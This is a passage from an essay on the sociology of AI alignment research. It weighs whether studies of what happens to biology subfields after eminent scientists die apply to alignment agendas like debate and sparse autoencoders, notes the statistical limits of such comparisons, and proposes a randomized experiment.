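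The cases offer better parallels for the entry of newcomers. AxBench and *How to Avoid Debate* both brought in outside methods and questioned the agenda's basic approach. Both appeared while the originators were alive and active, which suggests that alignment's leading figures deter outsiders less than eminent biologists do. Two examples can't establish that, and anyone put off by their fame would have left no paper to find.

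Alignment is likely to differ from biology because an originator who changes jobs can usually still answer questions, unlike a scientist who has died. Originators also choose when to leave, perhaps because an agenda is going badly or has become easy to hand over, so their absence is not the only cause of what happens next.

The alignment agendas are also young. The debate agenda is eight years old. The biologists who died had published an average of about 138 papers each, and their subfields had large literatures. If leading figures are most useful while a field is still settling its methods, as Azoulay and his co-authors think possible, losing an originator might do more harm in alignment than in biology.

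The effects probably also vary between the three cases. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over where research needs expensive equipment, and outsiders to take over more easily where people work alone or in very small groups. Training an SAE on GPT-4 is close to the first kind of research and proving theorems about debate is close to the second, so we would expect outsiders to enter debate theory more easily than large-scale SAE research. On the whole they have, though it took them eight years.

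A more serious limit is that the studies count only papers and citations, sometimes weighted by the journal. By that measure, the race to improve SAE reconstruction would look very successful, since it produced many papers that other people cited. The few papers that tested SAEs against linear probes would add to the total, but the count wouldn't show that their results cast doubt on the rest. Publication data can show whether people keep working on an agenda after its originators leave, but not whether their work helps solve the problem.

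Alignment research is also too small for these methods. The 8.6% estimate for newcomers rests on 452 deaths and has a standard error of 0.029 on a logarithmic scale. Precision improves roughly with the square root of the number of stars, so three stars would give

$$0.029 \times \sqrt{452/3} \approx 0.36$$

With an error that large, output would have to roughly double or halve before anyone could distinguish the change from chance, and the real effects in biology were far smaller.

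An experiment could avoid some of these problems. A funder could choose several agendas and recruit many teams to work on them for a few months from the published texts. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would also talk regularly with the originators. Judges would score the results without knowing which teams had done so. ARC's new contest on random networks would be a convenient place to start because anyone can measure an entry's error, but it would be less useful for learning about research taste, since ARC has already chosen the problem and the test.
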